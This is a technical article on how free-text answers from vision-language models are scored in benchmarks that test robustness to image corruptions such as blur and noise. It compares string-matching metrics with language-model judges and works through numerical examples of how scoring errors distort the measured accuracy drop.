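# Scoring free-text answers to questions about corrupted images

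## How a corruption test for image question answering is set up

A multimodal model takes an image and text as input and returns text. For example, given a photograph and a question about what the man in it is holding, the model returns a written answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini work this way, as do many downloadable models, such as the Qwen-VL series. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of images and questions with a correct answer (the reference answer) recorded for each question. Most benchmark images are sharp and well lit, but pictures taken on a phone in the rain or sent from a robot's camera over a bad connection often are not.

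A corruption test measures how much image damage affects a model's answers. Corruption is damage that nobody designed to fool the model, such as blur, sensor noise, heavy compression, fog or poor light. In an adversarial attack, by contrast, an attacker searches for a small change to the pixels that misleads one particular model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as an average, E[P(f(c(x)) = y)]. This is how often a classifier f returns the correct label y for an image x with corruption c, averaged over many images and corruptions. Adversarial robustness is instead the worst case over all small changes.

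In a corruption test, a model answers the same question about an image and a damaged copy of it. For example, a tester might give the model a photograph of a man with an umbrella and ask "What is the man holding?", with "umbrella" as the reference answer. The tester then blurs a copy of the photograph, asks the question again in the same words, and scores both answers by the same rule. Over several hundred questions, the share of right answers on undamaged images is the clean accuracy, and the share on damaged images is the corrupted accuracy.

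*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) changes only the image and keeps the question, the answer options, their order and the prompt fixed. If the blurred photographs came with different questions, a lower score might only mean that those questions were harder. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) also fixes the random seed for each image, so every model sees the same noisy copy. All but two of the models it tests generate text deterministically, so a changed answer has to come from the changed image. The two exceptions are "thinking" models, which need random sampling to work.

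### Why free text is harder to score than a class label

The design comes from image classification. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts) to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They applied each type at five levels of severity, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the validation set. They scored classifiers by top-1 error, the share of images for which the classifier's first choice was not the recorded class.

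Scoring a classifier requires no judgement. The classifier returns one of 1,000 class numbers however corrupted the image is, and a program checks whether that number matches the correct one.

A model that answers in free text can phrase a correct answer in many ways. On the clean photograph it might write "umbrella", "a black umbrella" or "He is holding an umbrella in his left hand and a bag in his right". On the blurred copy it might write "a long dark object, possibly an umbrella or a cane", or say that the picture is too blurry to tell. The test needs a rule for scoring each of these answers. Corruption can change how an answer is phrased as well as whether it is correct, so if the rule penalizes long or hedged answers, measured accuracy will fall even where the model has mostly changed its phrasing.

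The reference answer is also a problem, because a person normally wrote it while looking at the clean image. Suppose blur reduces an umbrella to a dark vertical shape. The reference answer is still "umbrella", so a model that guesses "umbrella" from the wet street scores higher than one that says it can't identify the object.

### Three answer formats

In a corruption test, the model answers by picking a letter from a list of options, writing a few words, or writing a longer description of the picture. *R-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses all three formats, with 495 questions each. Its reference answers are fewer than ten words long for short-answer questions and around 40 for descriptions.

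Li and colleagues also had five people answer the questions on corrupted images, and averaged their scores after leaving out the highest and the lowest. On a scale from 0 to 1, people scored 0.909 on multiple choice, 0.678 on short answers and 0.425 on descriptions, while GPT-4o scored 0.735, 0.712 and 0.414. Li and colleagues attribute the model's higher score on short answers to the openness of the questions, since different people gave different answers to the same question. The formats used different questions, so some of the fall in people's scores from 0.909 to 0.425 may reflect harder tasks. But people can describe photographs, and a perfect score in the open formats seems out of reach for reasons mostly unrelated to how well they see the image. A 0.42 for description therefore cannot be read like a 0.42 on multiple choice.

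### What a severity level means

Corruption tests have no common scale for severity. Li and colleagues define their three strengths by how the corruption affects human viewers. At low strength, a person can see that the corrupted image differs from the original. At middle strength, the difference in content is noticeable but does not affect understanding. At high strength, the damage is bad enough to mislead people, for instance about how many people are in the picture. By that definition, a careful viewer's answer at high strength could differ from the reference answer.

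Saxena and colleagues set their three severity levels by parameters. Gaussian blur has a radius of 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 pixels, and JPEG compression has a quality setting of 80, 50 or 20. They ordered the levels by how damaged the picture looks, but model accuracy does not always fall in that order. On one of their two question sets, the mildest glass blur (the effect of looking through frosted glass) lowered the accuracy of nine models by 8.1 percentage points on average, while the strongest darkening lowered it by 1.6. For the Qwen3-VL models, the loss from glass blur shrank as severity rose, from 7.0 points at low severity to 5.6 at middle and 4.1 at high.

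Some transformations also change the right answer. Saxena and colleagues include mirror-image flips and colour inversion, and they mark responses against the original answer letter. But a left-right flip changes the correct answer to a question about which car is on the left, and colour inversion changes the correct answer to a question about the car's colour. Their models lost 6.9 points under horizontal flips and 10.1 under inversion on the same question set. Saxena and colleagues treat these losses as a weakness of the models, but some of the loss may come from models correctly describing the altered image.

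### The benchmarks that recur

R-Bench is the only one of the four main benchmarks with free-text reference answers. Li and colleagues took images from seven existing datasets and added their own photographs, removed any that automatic quality checks marked as already degraded, and had people verify or rewrite the questions. Their 33 corruptions cover the steps between the scene and the model: the environment, the camera, conversion to digital form, encoding, transmission, decoding and later enhancement. For the first two steps, they also photographed real corruptions. They drove a camera robot around buildings, streets and garages, photographed a scene, and immediately photographed it again with, for example, an obstacle on the lens or the camera shaking. They tested 20 models, none newer than 2024, of which four are commercial (two from OpenAI, two from Google) and 16 are open.

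The R-Bench paper is inconsistent about how much data it has. The abstract gives 2,970 question-answer pairs, the list of contributions gives 2,970 pairs of clean and corrupted images, and the section on data collection gives 1,485 question-answer pairs. The figure of 2,970 probably counts each of 1,485 questions twice, once with the clean image and once with the corrupted one. The results fit this reading, because the multiple-choice scores are fractions of 161, 164 and 170 questions, which add up to 495, so each question seems to come with one corrupted copy at one strength. If so, R-Bench compares low and high strength on different questions, whereas Bench-C and VLM-RobustBench use every question at every severity.

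VLM-RobustBench has far more corruptions and a narrower answer format. Saxena and colleagues drew 869 questions from MMBench, a broad test of perception and reasoning, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which has harder academic questions with ten options each. They applied 42 corruptions at three severities and seven on/off transformations such as flips, for 133 settings in all. Each model also answered with the clean image and with no image, for a total of about 189,000 answers per model. In the main comparison, they prompted the model to reply with a single letter, so there was no free text to score.

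This benchmark has two versions. The preprint of March 2026 covers 11 open models, nine of them in the main comparison. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, also titled *VLM-RobustBench*, covers 15 models from five families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The 49 corruption types, 133 settings and main reported losses (about 8 points for mild glass blur, up to 34 for the worst case) are the same in both abstracts. The question counts and all per-model figures attributed to Saxena and colleagues come from the preprint.

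Sui and colleagues' benchmark, Bench-C, has 849 multiple-choice questions, which they selected partly because models' answers to them shift under corruption. Applying 19 corruptions at five severities each gives 80,655 corrupted image-question pairs. They tested 13 models that expose the raw score for each answer option, so they can measure a change in those scores even when the chosen letter stays the same.

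MMCBench, presented in *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2024), has no reference answers. In its image-to-text part, each model describes a picture in as much detail as possible, and the score is the similarity between texts, or between a text and the clean image. Zhang and colleagues picked 1,000 images on which three older captioning models had been least consistent under corruption, and added a random set for comparison.

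| Benchmark | Data | Corruptions | Answer format | Scoring | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Bench, Li and colleagues | 2,970 question-answer pairs by the abstract; 1,485 questions, 495 per format, by the data section | 33, at 3 strengths | Multiple choice, short answer, description | Option letter, or a language model's judgement against the reference answer | 20 |
| VLM-RobustBench, Saxena and colleagues (preprint) | 869 MMBench and 532 MMMU-Pro questions | 49 types, 133 settings | Multiple choice | Answer letter against the reference letter | 11 (15 in the ICML version) |
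| Bench-C, Sui and colleagues | 849 questions | 19, at 5 severities | Multiple choice | Top option against the reference option, plus the scores of all options | 13 |
| MMCBench, Zhang and colleagues | 1,000 hard images and a random set | 29, at 2 intensities | Description | Similarity to the clean image or to the model's own description of it | 39 |

### The four outcomes of a pair

When the scoring rule marks each answer as either right or wrong, each pair of answers has one of four outcomes. The model can be right on both images (right-right), only the clean one (right-wrong), only the corrupted one (wrong-right), or neither (wrong-wrong). Clean accuracy is the share of pairs that are right-right or right-wrong, and corrupted accuracy is the share that are right-right or wrong-right.

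Sui and colleagues counted these outcomes over all their models and corruptions, just over a million pairs. Right-right made up 39.9%, right-wrong 12.0%, wrong-right 4.8% and wrong-wrong 43.2%. Corruption therefore made 23% of the right answers wrong and 10% of the wrong answers right. Because the questions were chosen for their sensitivity, these shares are a poor guide to how often corruption spoils an answer in ordinary use. On MMBench, where Saxena and colleagues sampled across question categories without looking for sensitive items, 6.3% of pairs were right-wrong at high severity and 1.8% were wrong-right.

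A model sometimes answers wrongly on the clean image and correctly on the blurred one, which is called a wrong-right pair. Blur adds no information, but a model whose answer varies between two options can land on the correct one by chance, and this happens more easily when the question lists the options. Sui and colleagues attribute most such gains to instability in the model's choices. Saxena and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-4B had more wrong-right than right-wrong pairs on MMMU-Pro, and took this as strong evidence that the model barely used the images there.

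Free-text answers are harder to sort with certainty into right-right and right-wrong pairs. R-Bench gives short answers and descriptions a score between 0 and 1, so someone would have to choose a cut-off before any of those pairs could count as right-wrong. And if a scoring rule rejects a correct but long-winded answer to the corrupted image, a right-right pair is counted as right-wrong even though both answers were correct.

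The split among the four outcomes can differ greatly between models. For example, two hypothetical models, A and B, each answer the same 100 questions, once with the clean image and once with a corrupted copy.

| | Right-right | Right-wrong | Wrong-right | Wrong-wrong | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 20 | 2 | 8 | 90% | 72% |
| Model B | 52 | 8 | 4 | 36 | 60% | 56% |

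Clean and corrupted accuracy do not determine the four counts. A model with 62 right-right, 28 right-wrong, 10 wrong-right and no wrong-wrong pairs would also score 90% and 72%, but its answers would change between right and wrong on 38 questions, compared with 22 for model A. Readers cannot tell these two models apart if a benchmark publishes only the two accuracies.

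## Comparing free-text answers with reference answers by string matching

String matching requires the least human effort of any way to score a free-text answer. A program compares the model's answer with the reference answer by characters or words, so nobody has to read either. Some matching rules allow more variation in wording than others, which affects how they score the longer or more hedged answers a model may give about a corrupted image.

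### Normalisation, exact match and containment

Most string-matching rules start with normalisation, which removes differences that don't affect meaning. The official scoring script for VQA, a large set of questions about photographs, converts text to lower case, deletes articles and most punctuation, and turns number words into digits. "A bus." becomes "bus", and "two" becomes "2".

Exact match then compares the normalised answer a with the normalised reference r:

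EM(a, r) = 1 if norm(a) = norm(r), otherwise 0

If a question has several accepted answers, an answer that matches any of them scores 1. If the reference is "bus", the answer "A bus." scores 1, while "city bus", "coach" and "It's a bus" score 0.

A looser rule checks whether the answer contains the reference:

Contains(a, r) = 1 if norm(r) appears inside norm(a), otherwise 0

If the reference answer is "bus" and any answer containing it scores 1, then "It's a bus" scores 1, but so does "It is not a bus". If the program searches for characters instead of whole words, "a business sign" also scores 1. A model can also raise its score by listing possibilities, because "a bus, a truck or a van" contains "bus".

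### Soft accuracy over ten human answers

People looking at the same photograph often give different answers, so VQA has ten human answers for each question. An answer gets full credit if at least three people gave it, and partial credit if one or two did:

Acc(a) = min(n / 3, 1), where n is the number of people who gave answer a

The official script calculates this for each of the ten possible groups of nine people and averages the results, so that researchers can score each person against the other nine in the same way. An answer then scores 0.3 if one person gave it, 0.6 if two did, 0.9 if three did, and 1 if four or more did.

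For example, suppose seven people answered "bus", two "city bus" and one "vehicle". A model scores 1 for "bus", 0.6 for "city bus", 0.3 for "vehicle" and 0 for "It's a bus", since nobody wrote a full sentence. This rule allows for differences in people's word choice, but like exact match, it gives no credit to a correct sentence when the reference answers are only words or short phrases.

### Edit distance for text reading

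Some questions ask the model to read text in the image, such as the year on a calendar. A model that misreads one character of a long name has still read most of it, so benchmarks for reading documents often give partial credit by edit distance. This is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. The usual score is ANLS (average normalised Levenshtein similarity). For one answer, it is:

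s = 1 − d / L if d / L is below 0.5, otherwise 0

Here d is the edit distance and L is the length of the longer string. If a question has several reference answers, it gets the highest of their scores, and ANLS is the average score over all questions.

Suppose the calendar reads 2013. The answer "2018" has one wrong character out of four, so it scores 0.75. The answer "The year is 2013" is correct, but twelve of its sixteen characters are extra, so it scores 0. Edit distance works well for misspelt street names, which are still recognisable after a small error, but badly for numbers and for models that answer in sentences.

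### Word-overlap metrics for descriptions

Exact match doesn't work for descriptions, because two people almost never describe a picture in the same words. Researchers instead measure how much a description overlaps with one or more human descriptions.

BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of the model's word sequences also appear in a reference. For each length n from one to four words, p_n is the share of the model's sequences that match, and the score is their geometric mean:

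BLEU = BP × (p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4)^(1/4)

BP is a penalty for descriptions shorter than the reference. It equals 1 for longer ones.

METEOR matches single words and also accepts word stems and synonyms. From precision P (the share of the model's words that match) and recall R (the share of the reference's words that match), the original version calculates:

METEOR = 10PR / (R + 9P) × (1 − 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³)

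A chunk is a run of matching words in the same order as in the reference. The formula gives recall nine times the weight of precision, so extra words lower the score only slightly.

SPICE compares content instead of word order. A parser breaks each description into objects, attributes and relations, and the score is 2PR / (P + R), where P and R are precision and recall over those items. "A bus on a wet street" gives four items: bus, street, wet street, and bus on street.

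CIDEr represents each description by its sequences of one to four words, and gives a sequence more weight the fewer images have it in their references, so "bus" counts for more than "a". The score is the cosine similarity between the weighted sequences of the model's description and those of each reference, averaged over the references and the four sequence lengths. The common version multiplies this by ten and penalises differences in length between the descriptions, and papers usually multiply by a further 100. Reported scores can therefore exceed 100. They also depend on the collection of images, because the weights are calculated from it.

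The table shows three descriptions scored against the single reference "a bus on a wet street". It leaves out CIDEr because calculating CIDEr's weights requires a whole collection of references.

| Description | BLEU | METEOR | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a vehicle on a wet street" | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| "a car on a wet street" | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| "there is a bus on a wet street in the rain" | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

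All three metrics give the vague description and the wrong one the same score. BLEU also ranks the longest description last, although only that description mentions the bus.

### One question under three rules

Suppose a tester asks "What is parked at the kerb?" about a photograph of a bus, and the ten human answers split seven, two and one, as before. For exact match and containment, the reference is the most common answer, "bus". The model answers "Bus." on the clean image. The other rows show answers it might give after the tester blurs the photograph.

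| Answer | Exact match | Contains "bus" | Soft accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: "Bus." | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blurred: "City bus" | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Blurred: "It looks like a bus, though the photo is blurry" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blurred: "It could be a bus or a truck" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blurred: "A vehicle" | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Blurred: "Truck" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Exact match scores every blurred answer 0, which overstates how much the corruption harmed the model's ability to answer. "City bus" and the sentence about the blurry photo are both correct, and their scores fell only because the wording changed. The score for "Truck" fell because the answer is wrong. "A vehicle" is true but less specific, so the model has lost some content as well as changed its wording.

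Containment can be too lenient, because it gives full credit to "It could be a bus or a truck" when the reference answer is "bus". A model that hedges more as images get worse could therefore keep a high score even as it becomes less sure what they show.

### When the error cancels in a drop

The errors from a crude matching rule can be expected to cancel in the accuracy drop (clean accuracy minus corrupted accuracy) only if the model words its answers the same way on clean and corrupted images.

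Let c be the true share of correct answers, a the share of correct answers that the rule marks right, and f the share of wrong answers that it marks right. Then:

measured accuracy = a × c + f × (1 − c)

If a and f are the same for clean and corrupted images, the measured drop is (a − f) times the true drop. So a crude rule understates the drop even when corruption doesn't change how answers are worded, though by the same factor for every corruption.

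For example, suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on clean images and 70% on corrupted ones. If exact match rejects a tenth of the correct answers on both, measured accuracy falls from 72% to 63%, a drop of 9 points instead of 10. If the model writes longer answers to corrupted images and exact match rejects a quarter of the correct ones there, measured accuracy falls from 72% to 52.5%. Of that 19.5-point drop, 9 points come from the model getting more answers wrong and 10.5 from the change in wording.

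Containment can instead understate the drop in accuracy. Suppose it marks every correct answer right, but also 2% of wrong answers on clean images and 15% on corrupted ones, because the model has started to list options. The same model's accuracy, which truly drops by 10 points, then appears to drop by 5.9 points under containment and 19.5 under exact match.

A tester can also take measurements before the model writes its answer, to separate failures of vision from failures of wording. In *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), researchers added noise, blur and snow to Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs with labelled objects, and measured the resulting loss at different stages inside each model, including the projection that passes visual information to the language model. A loss that appears only in the written answer must arise after that projection, but it could come from the language model's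 reasoning or its phrasing.

### Corrupted TextVQA and GQA

Usama, Asim and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions*, scored short free-text answers by string matching. They tested one open model from 2023, LLaVA 1.5, on 5,000 TextVQA questions about text in photographs and 12,578 GQA questions about objects and their relationships. They applied 19 corruptions at five severities to the images in both sets. A TextVQA answer counted as correct if it matched any accepted human answer, while a GQA answer had to match a single reference.

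Clean accuracy was 57.5% on TextVQA and 62.5% on GQA. These are some of the approximate accuracies they give for the highest severity:

| Corruption | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 54% | just above 54% |
| Impulse noise (random black and white pixels) | 53% | 50% |
| Glass blur | 56% | just below 50% |
| Zoom blur | 45% | just above 51% |
| Reduced contrast | 51.6% | 52.7% |
| Elastic distortion | 51.6% | 49.3% |
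| Pixelation | 45% | 45% |

GQA accuracy fell further than TextVQA accuracy for every corruption in the table except zoom blur. For example, impulse noise cut accuracy by about 12 points on GQA and 4 or 5 on TextVQA. Usama and colleagues attribute such differences to the tasks and the image encoder, which they argue relies more on coarse structure than on fine detail. But the scoring rules also differed. If corruption changes a model's answer from "couch" to "sofa", the model loses the point on GQA but may keep it on TextVQA, where someone may have written "sofa" as a reference answer. These results don't show how much of the gap comes from GQA's stricter rule. Rescoring GQA with a list of synonyms would help measure this.

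Usama and colleagues argue that short answers, typically one word, eliminate variation in phrasing that could confound the results. This argument works well for GQA's yes/no questions, such as "Is it overcast?", but is weaker for questions about objects, where a one-word answer can still change from "bus" to "vehicle".

Some of their descriptions also conflict with each other or with their figures, so the figures are more useful than the explanations. Their section on blur calls glass blur the mildest blur for TextVQA, at 56%, but their overall analysis lists it among the corruptions with the fastest and most severe decline. They describe contrast as having little effect on GQA and a more noticeable effect on TextVQA, but as severity rose, accuracy fell slightly more on GQA (from 59% to 52.7%) than on TextVQA (from 57.4% to 51.6%).

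The clean score on TextVQA also depends heavily on the set-up. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, trained a model of the same LLaVA 1.5 design and measured 42.9% on 500 randomly sampled TextVQA images, about 15 points below Usama and colleagues' figure. The sample, the training run and the scoring may all contribute to the difference. The prompt may also matter, because LLaVA's public TextVQA script adds words to it that a separate text-reading program found in the image. If Usama and colleagues used that script with the words from the clean images, the model could have copied some answers from the prompt however badly the image was damaged, which would help explain why accuracy fell so little at the highest severity.

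### Scores that rise under noise

Ryan, Ip and colleagues (2026) also used GQA in *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning*, to test whether models become more robust when some of their training examples include a written caption of the image. They trained five small models, each with captions on 0%, 25% or 50% of the examples, tested them under three kinds of noise at five severities, and reported the relative change from clean accuracy.

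A 4-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision model trained with 25% captions became more accurate as the noise got stronger. At the highest severity, its accuracy was 9.2% higher than on clean images. Ryan and colleagues suggest that such models learn to use the text when the image is unclear.

All 15 models that Ryan and colleagues trained had clean accuracy between 28.6% and 39.7% on GQA, far below the 62.5% that Usama and colleagues measured for the older LLaVA 1.5. Ryan and colleagues do not describe how they matched the answers. If they used exact match, some of the gap could come from correct answers in the wrong format. Noise could then raise the score by making the model answer more briefly, even if it recognized less of the image. The models may also have been worse at GQA, since Ryan and colleagues trained them from base models with their own mixture of data. Comparing the length of answers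 to clean and noisy images would show whether wording affected the scores.

The gain is also small in absolute terms. The model trained with captions went from 28.6% to about 31.2% correct, while the same model trained without captions went from 33.3% to about 33.1%. So the model with the better robustness score still gave fewer right answers on the noisiest images.

For the largest SmolVLM model, adding captions to half of the training examples reduced the accuracy loss at the highest severity from 9.7% to 7.0%, relative to clean accuracy. Both versions had a clean accuracy of 39.7%, so the difference is about one percentage point of accuracy. A slight change in how often a model answers in a full sentence could produce a difference this small.

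### Caption scores under noise

Malik and colleagues mainly study adversarial attacks, but they also add random noise to images as a defence, because it disrupts the attacker's carefully chosen pixels. On clean images, this noise is an ordinary corruption, and it barely affected LLaVA's CIDEr score for captions or its accuracy on questions. Both measures depend on wording, so the stable scores suggest that neither the content nor the wording of LLaVA's outputs changed much, at least on average.

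A loss in CIDEr can't be compared with a loss in accuracy, because the captioning and question-answering tasks use different images and scales. In their results, the standard model's CIDEr on clean images was 121 on COCO and 79 on Flickr30k, two collections of photographs with human captions. Training that model on attacked images lowered its average CIDEr on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8, a loss of 45%, and its average question-answering accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5%, a loss of 33%. The larger loss in CIDEr doesn't show that the training harmed captioning more than question answering.

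### Whether string rules are good enough

Li and colleagues chose a language model over BLEU, CIDEr and SPICE to score answers in R-Bench. They argue that these metrics tend to penalise errors rather than reward correct answers, so a stronger model that gives a more complete answer can score lower. They see this as a particular problem when comparing a model's answers to the clean and corrupted versions of an image, because two good descriptions may mention different details.

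The bus example supports this argument for BLEU, which gave its lowest rank to the only description that mentioned the bus. The argument is weaker for SPICE, which ranked that description first, and it doesn't apply to METEOR in this example. But all three metrics scored "vehicle" and "car" the same, and a test of blurry images needs to distinguish those answers.

The main advantages of string rules are low cost and reproducibility. Usama and colleagues' test produced about 1.67 million answers to corrupted images from a single model. A program can score those on an ordinary computer at almost no cost, and rerunning it on the same answers gives the same result. Li and colleagues have a language model judge each answer five times to even out chance, which would take more than eight million calls for a test of that size.

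String matching also works well for reading text in images, since there are few ways to write the right answer. Exact match is safer for numbers, because edit distance could give "2018" credit when the sign shows "2013", but edit distance suits long names. Both rules need a prompt that keeps answers short, and a model may follow that instruction less reliably when the image is hard to read.

A tester can check whether answer length affects the measured drop in accuracy with little extra work, by scoring the same answers with both exact match and containment. If the two rules give similar drops, changes in answer length probably matter little, although both rules would count a change from "bus" to "coach" as an error if the reference is "bus". If the drops differ widely, someone should mark a sample of the answers to clean and corrupted images by hand.

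## Using a language model to judge free-text answers

Exact match is often too strict and containment too lenient. A model judge can avoid both problems. The judge is usually a language model that receives the question, the reference answer and the answer to score, and returns a verdict. But judges sometimes accept a wrong answer because it sounds plausible. This matters in a corruption test because damaged images could lead the tested models to give more such answers.

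### What the judge receives and returns

Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023), in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, introduced LAVE, an early judge for questions about images. The judge does not receive the image. Its prompt contains a description of the task, eight worked examples, the question, the reference answers and the answer to score. The judge writes a short explanation and then gives a rating r of 1 (incorrect), 2 (ambiguous or incomplete) or 3 (correct). A program converts this to a score of 0, 0.5 or 1:

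score = (r − 1) / 2

The program also drops any reference answer that people gave less than a quarter as often as the most common one before it builds the prompt. For the photograph of the bus, where seven people answered "bus", two "city bus" and one "vehicle", the judge would receive "bus" and "city bus" but not "vehicle".

The worked examples affect how the judge treats vague answers. In one, the question asks what type of fruit is in the picture, the reference is "apple", and the answer "fruit" gets a rating of 1. In another, the question asks for a number of people, the references range from two to four, and the answer "a few" gets a 2. If a model calls a blurred bus "a vehicle", the judge could follow either example, and the model would lose half a point or a whole one. Since models may give vaguer answers as images get worse, a corruption benchmark should publish its judge's prompt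 and include an example of a vague answer to a damaged image.

Other judges have narrower tasks. In *CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025), the judge marks only whether an answer is correct, given the question and the reference. *LogiScope-VQA* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to extract the main conclusion from an open answer, then matches it with the reference. Extraction should reduce the effect of wordiness. But if the answer is "possibly a bus, possibly a truck", the judge still has to determine what the conclusion is.

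### R-Bench's scoring procedure

Li and colleagues use a GPT model as the judge for R-Bench and give it only text. The procedure depends on the answer format:

- **Multiple choice.** If the model replies with an option letter, a direct check of the letter is enough. Otherwise, GPT decides whether the reply has the same meaning as the correct option. The score is 0 or 1.
- **Short answers.** GPT compares the answer with the reference answer and scores it from 0 to 1 for completeness, precision and relevance.
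- **Descriptions.** GPT scores how well the description covers each point in the reference description. If the reference mentions a bus, a wet street and a woman with an umbrella, a description that mentions only the bus and the street would score about two thirds, assuming that the points have equal weight.

GPT scores each answer five times, and the final score is a weighted average. Li and colleagues don't explain the weights or how the three criteria for short answers combine. The way the criteria combine could make a large difference to the scores of wrong answers. "A truck" is a relevant answer to "What is parked at the kerb?" even if the vehicle is a bus, so it may get partial credit for relevance. Under the rule for descriptions, a model seems to get no credit for accurately describing something that the reference leaves out.

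Scoring each answer five times reduces random variation in the judge's verdicts, but it doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time. Libovický and colleagues found that their judge tended to misjudge answers to the same questions whichever model had answered them, such as questions about the singer Karel Gott and the football club Baník Ostrava. Zhou and colleagues instead run each test three times and average the results, which also reduces random variation from the tested model's answers but wouldn't remove a consistent error by the judge.

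Li and colleagues acknowledge that because R-Bench relies on a text-only GPT, it is suitable for comparing models but not for scoring individual answers. *Robust-U1* (2026), for example, compares models on R-Bench and reports the best overall score for its own method, in which a model first restores a clean version of the corrupted image. That score combines all three formats, so it depends partly on how R-Bench's judge scores short answers and descriptions.

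### Whether the judge sees the image

LAVE, R-Bench and CUS-QA use text-only judges, which can compare an answer only with what the reference mentions. If the reference is "bus" and a model answers "a bus and a bicycle", a text-only judge cannot check whether the image shows a bicycle. It might accept the answer because it includes the bus, or reject it because of the extra object.

A tester could instead show the clean image to a multimodal judge, which could look for the bicycle but might misread the picture. The judge would also give full credit for a lucky guess. If blur hides the bicycle completely and the model mentions one because streets often have bicycles, the judge could find the bicycle in the clean image and mark the answer correct.

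Showing the judge the corrupted image would change the score to measure whether an answer fits what is still visible, so "a large vehicle" could be fully correct for a badly blurred bus. But the corruption would also cause the judge to make errors, probably more of them as severity increases. If the judge is similar to the tested model, both may mistake the blurred bus for a truck, and the judge would then accept the wrong answer.

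The table shows how the three designs could treat some answers. In this example, the clean photograph shows a bus and a small bicycle, and the blur leaves only a large dark box.

| Answer to the blurred photograph | Text-only judge, reference "bus" | Judge with the clean image | Judge with the blurred image |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A bus" | Correct | Correct | Possibly correct |
| "A bus and a bicycle" | Can't check the bicycle | Correct | Can't see the bicycle |
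| "A large vehicle" | Half credit or none, depending on the prompt | Half credit or none, depending on the prompt | Correct |
| "A truck" | Wrong | Wrong | Possibly correct |

Mañas and colleagues tested something close to the clean-image design by adding a human-written caption of the image to the judge's prompt. They measured how closely the judge's ranking of answers matched the ranking from human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The caption raised overall agreement only from 0.667 to 0.669. It helped slightly on questions with only one reference answer, for instance raising agreement from 0.616 to 0.635 for one model. They also read 100 examples themselves, and needed the image to judge the answer in 12 cases and found it helpful in another 11.

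These results suggest that text-only judges lose little by not seeing ordinary photographs, where the reference answers already cover most of the relevant content. They may lose more in a corruption test. If blur leads a model to mention objects that no reference includes, the judge will need the image more often to check whether those objects are there.

### How judge errors change the measured drop

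The formula for errors in string matching also works for judges. Here a and f are the shares of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and c is still the true accuracy:

measured accuracy = a × c + f × (1 − c)

Suppose a model's true accuracy falls from 80% on clean images to 60% on corrupted ones, and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Measured accuracy is then 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 77% on clean images and 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 59% on corrupted ones. The measured drop is 18 points, close to the true drop of 20.

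But the judge may accept more wrong answers about corrupted images, because a model looking at a blurred bus is likely to name something similar, such as a van or a tram. If f rises to 15% on corrupted images, measured accuracy there is 63%, and the drop is only 14 points. The judge could also reject more correct answers there, for example because those answers are more hedged. The table shows the effect of each change, using the same true accuracies.

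| Judge's behaviour on corrupted images | a | f | Measured corrupted accuracy | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as on clean images | 95% | 5% | 59% | 18 points |
| Accepts more wrong answers | 95% | 15% | 63% | 14 points |
| Rejects more correct answers | 85% | 5% | 53% | 24 points |
| Both | 85% | 15% | 57% | 20 points |

The last row gives exactly the right drop, but only because two errors happen to cancel. A measured drop that looks reasonable is therefore weak evidence that the judge is accurate.

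If f, the share of wrong answers the judge marks correct, rises on corrupted images, the measured drop in accuracy shrinks by the rise multiplied by the share of answers that are wrong. A 10-point rise in f hides 4 points of the drop when accuracy on corrupted images is 60%, and 7 points when it is 30%. The same rise therefore hides the most damage at high severity, when models get the most answers wrong.

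A judge that accepts some wrong answers can also reverse the robustness ranking of two models. Suppose model A's true accuracy falls from 80% on clean images to 60% on corrupted ones, and model B's falls from 80% to 64%. If the judge accepts 15% of A's wrong answers to corrupted images because they are plausible, but only 5% of B's, and makes no other errors, the measured drops are 14 points for A and 14.2 for B. A then looks slightly more robust, even though its true drop is 4 points larger.

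The same formula works for scores between 0 and 1 if a is the average score of correct answers and f the average score of wrong ones. Partial credit for wrong answers raises f, which makes score drops smaller. This may partly explain why R-Bench's short-answer scores are stable. Averaged over the 20 models, they fell by about 1 point from low to high corruption strength, while multiple-choice scores fell by about 6. But the two formats use different questions, and the short-answer questions may be easier to answer from a damaged image.

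### How often judges agree with people

Mañas and colleagues collected human ratings of about 22,100 answers that four models gave to questions about photographs. Five people rated each answer as correct or incorrect after looking at the image. Unlike the judge, they did not see the reference answers. An answer scored 1 if at least four people accepted it, 0.5 if two or three did, and 0 otherwise.

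LAVE, with GPT-3.5 as the judge, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these human scores, compared with 0.60 for VQA's string-matching rule. String matching gave little or no credit to 3,601 answers (16%) that at least four of the five people accepted, but gave more than half credit to only 379 answers (1.7%) that people rejected. So string matching was mostly too strict, and the judge corrected many of these errors, especially for long answers and synonyms.

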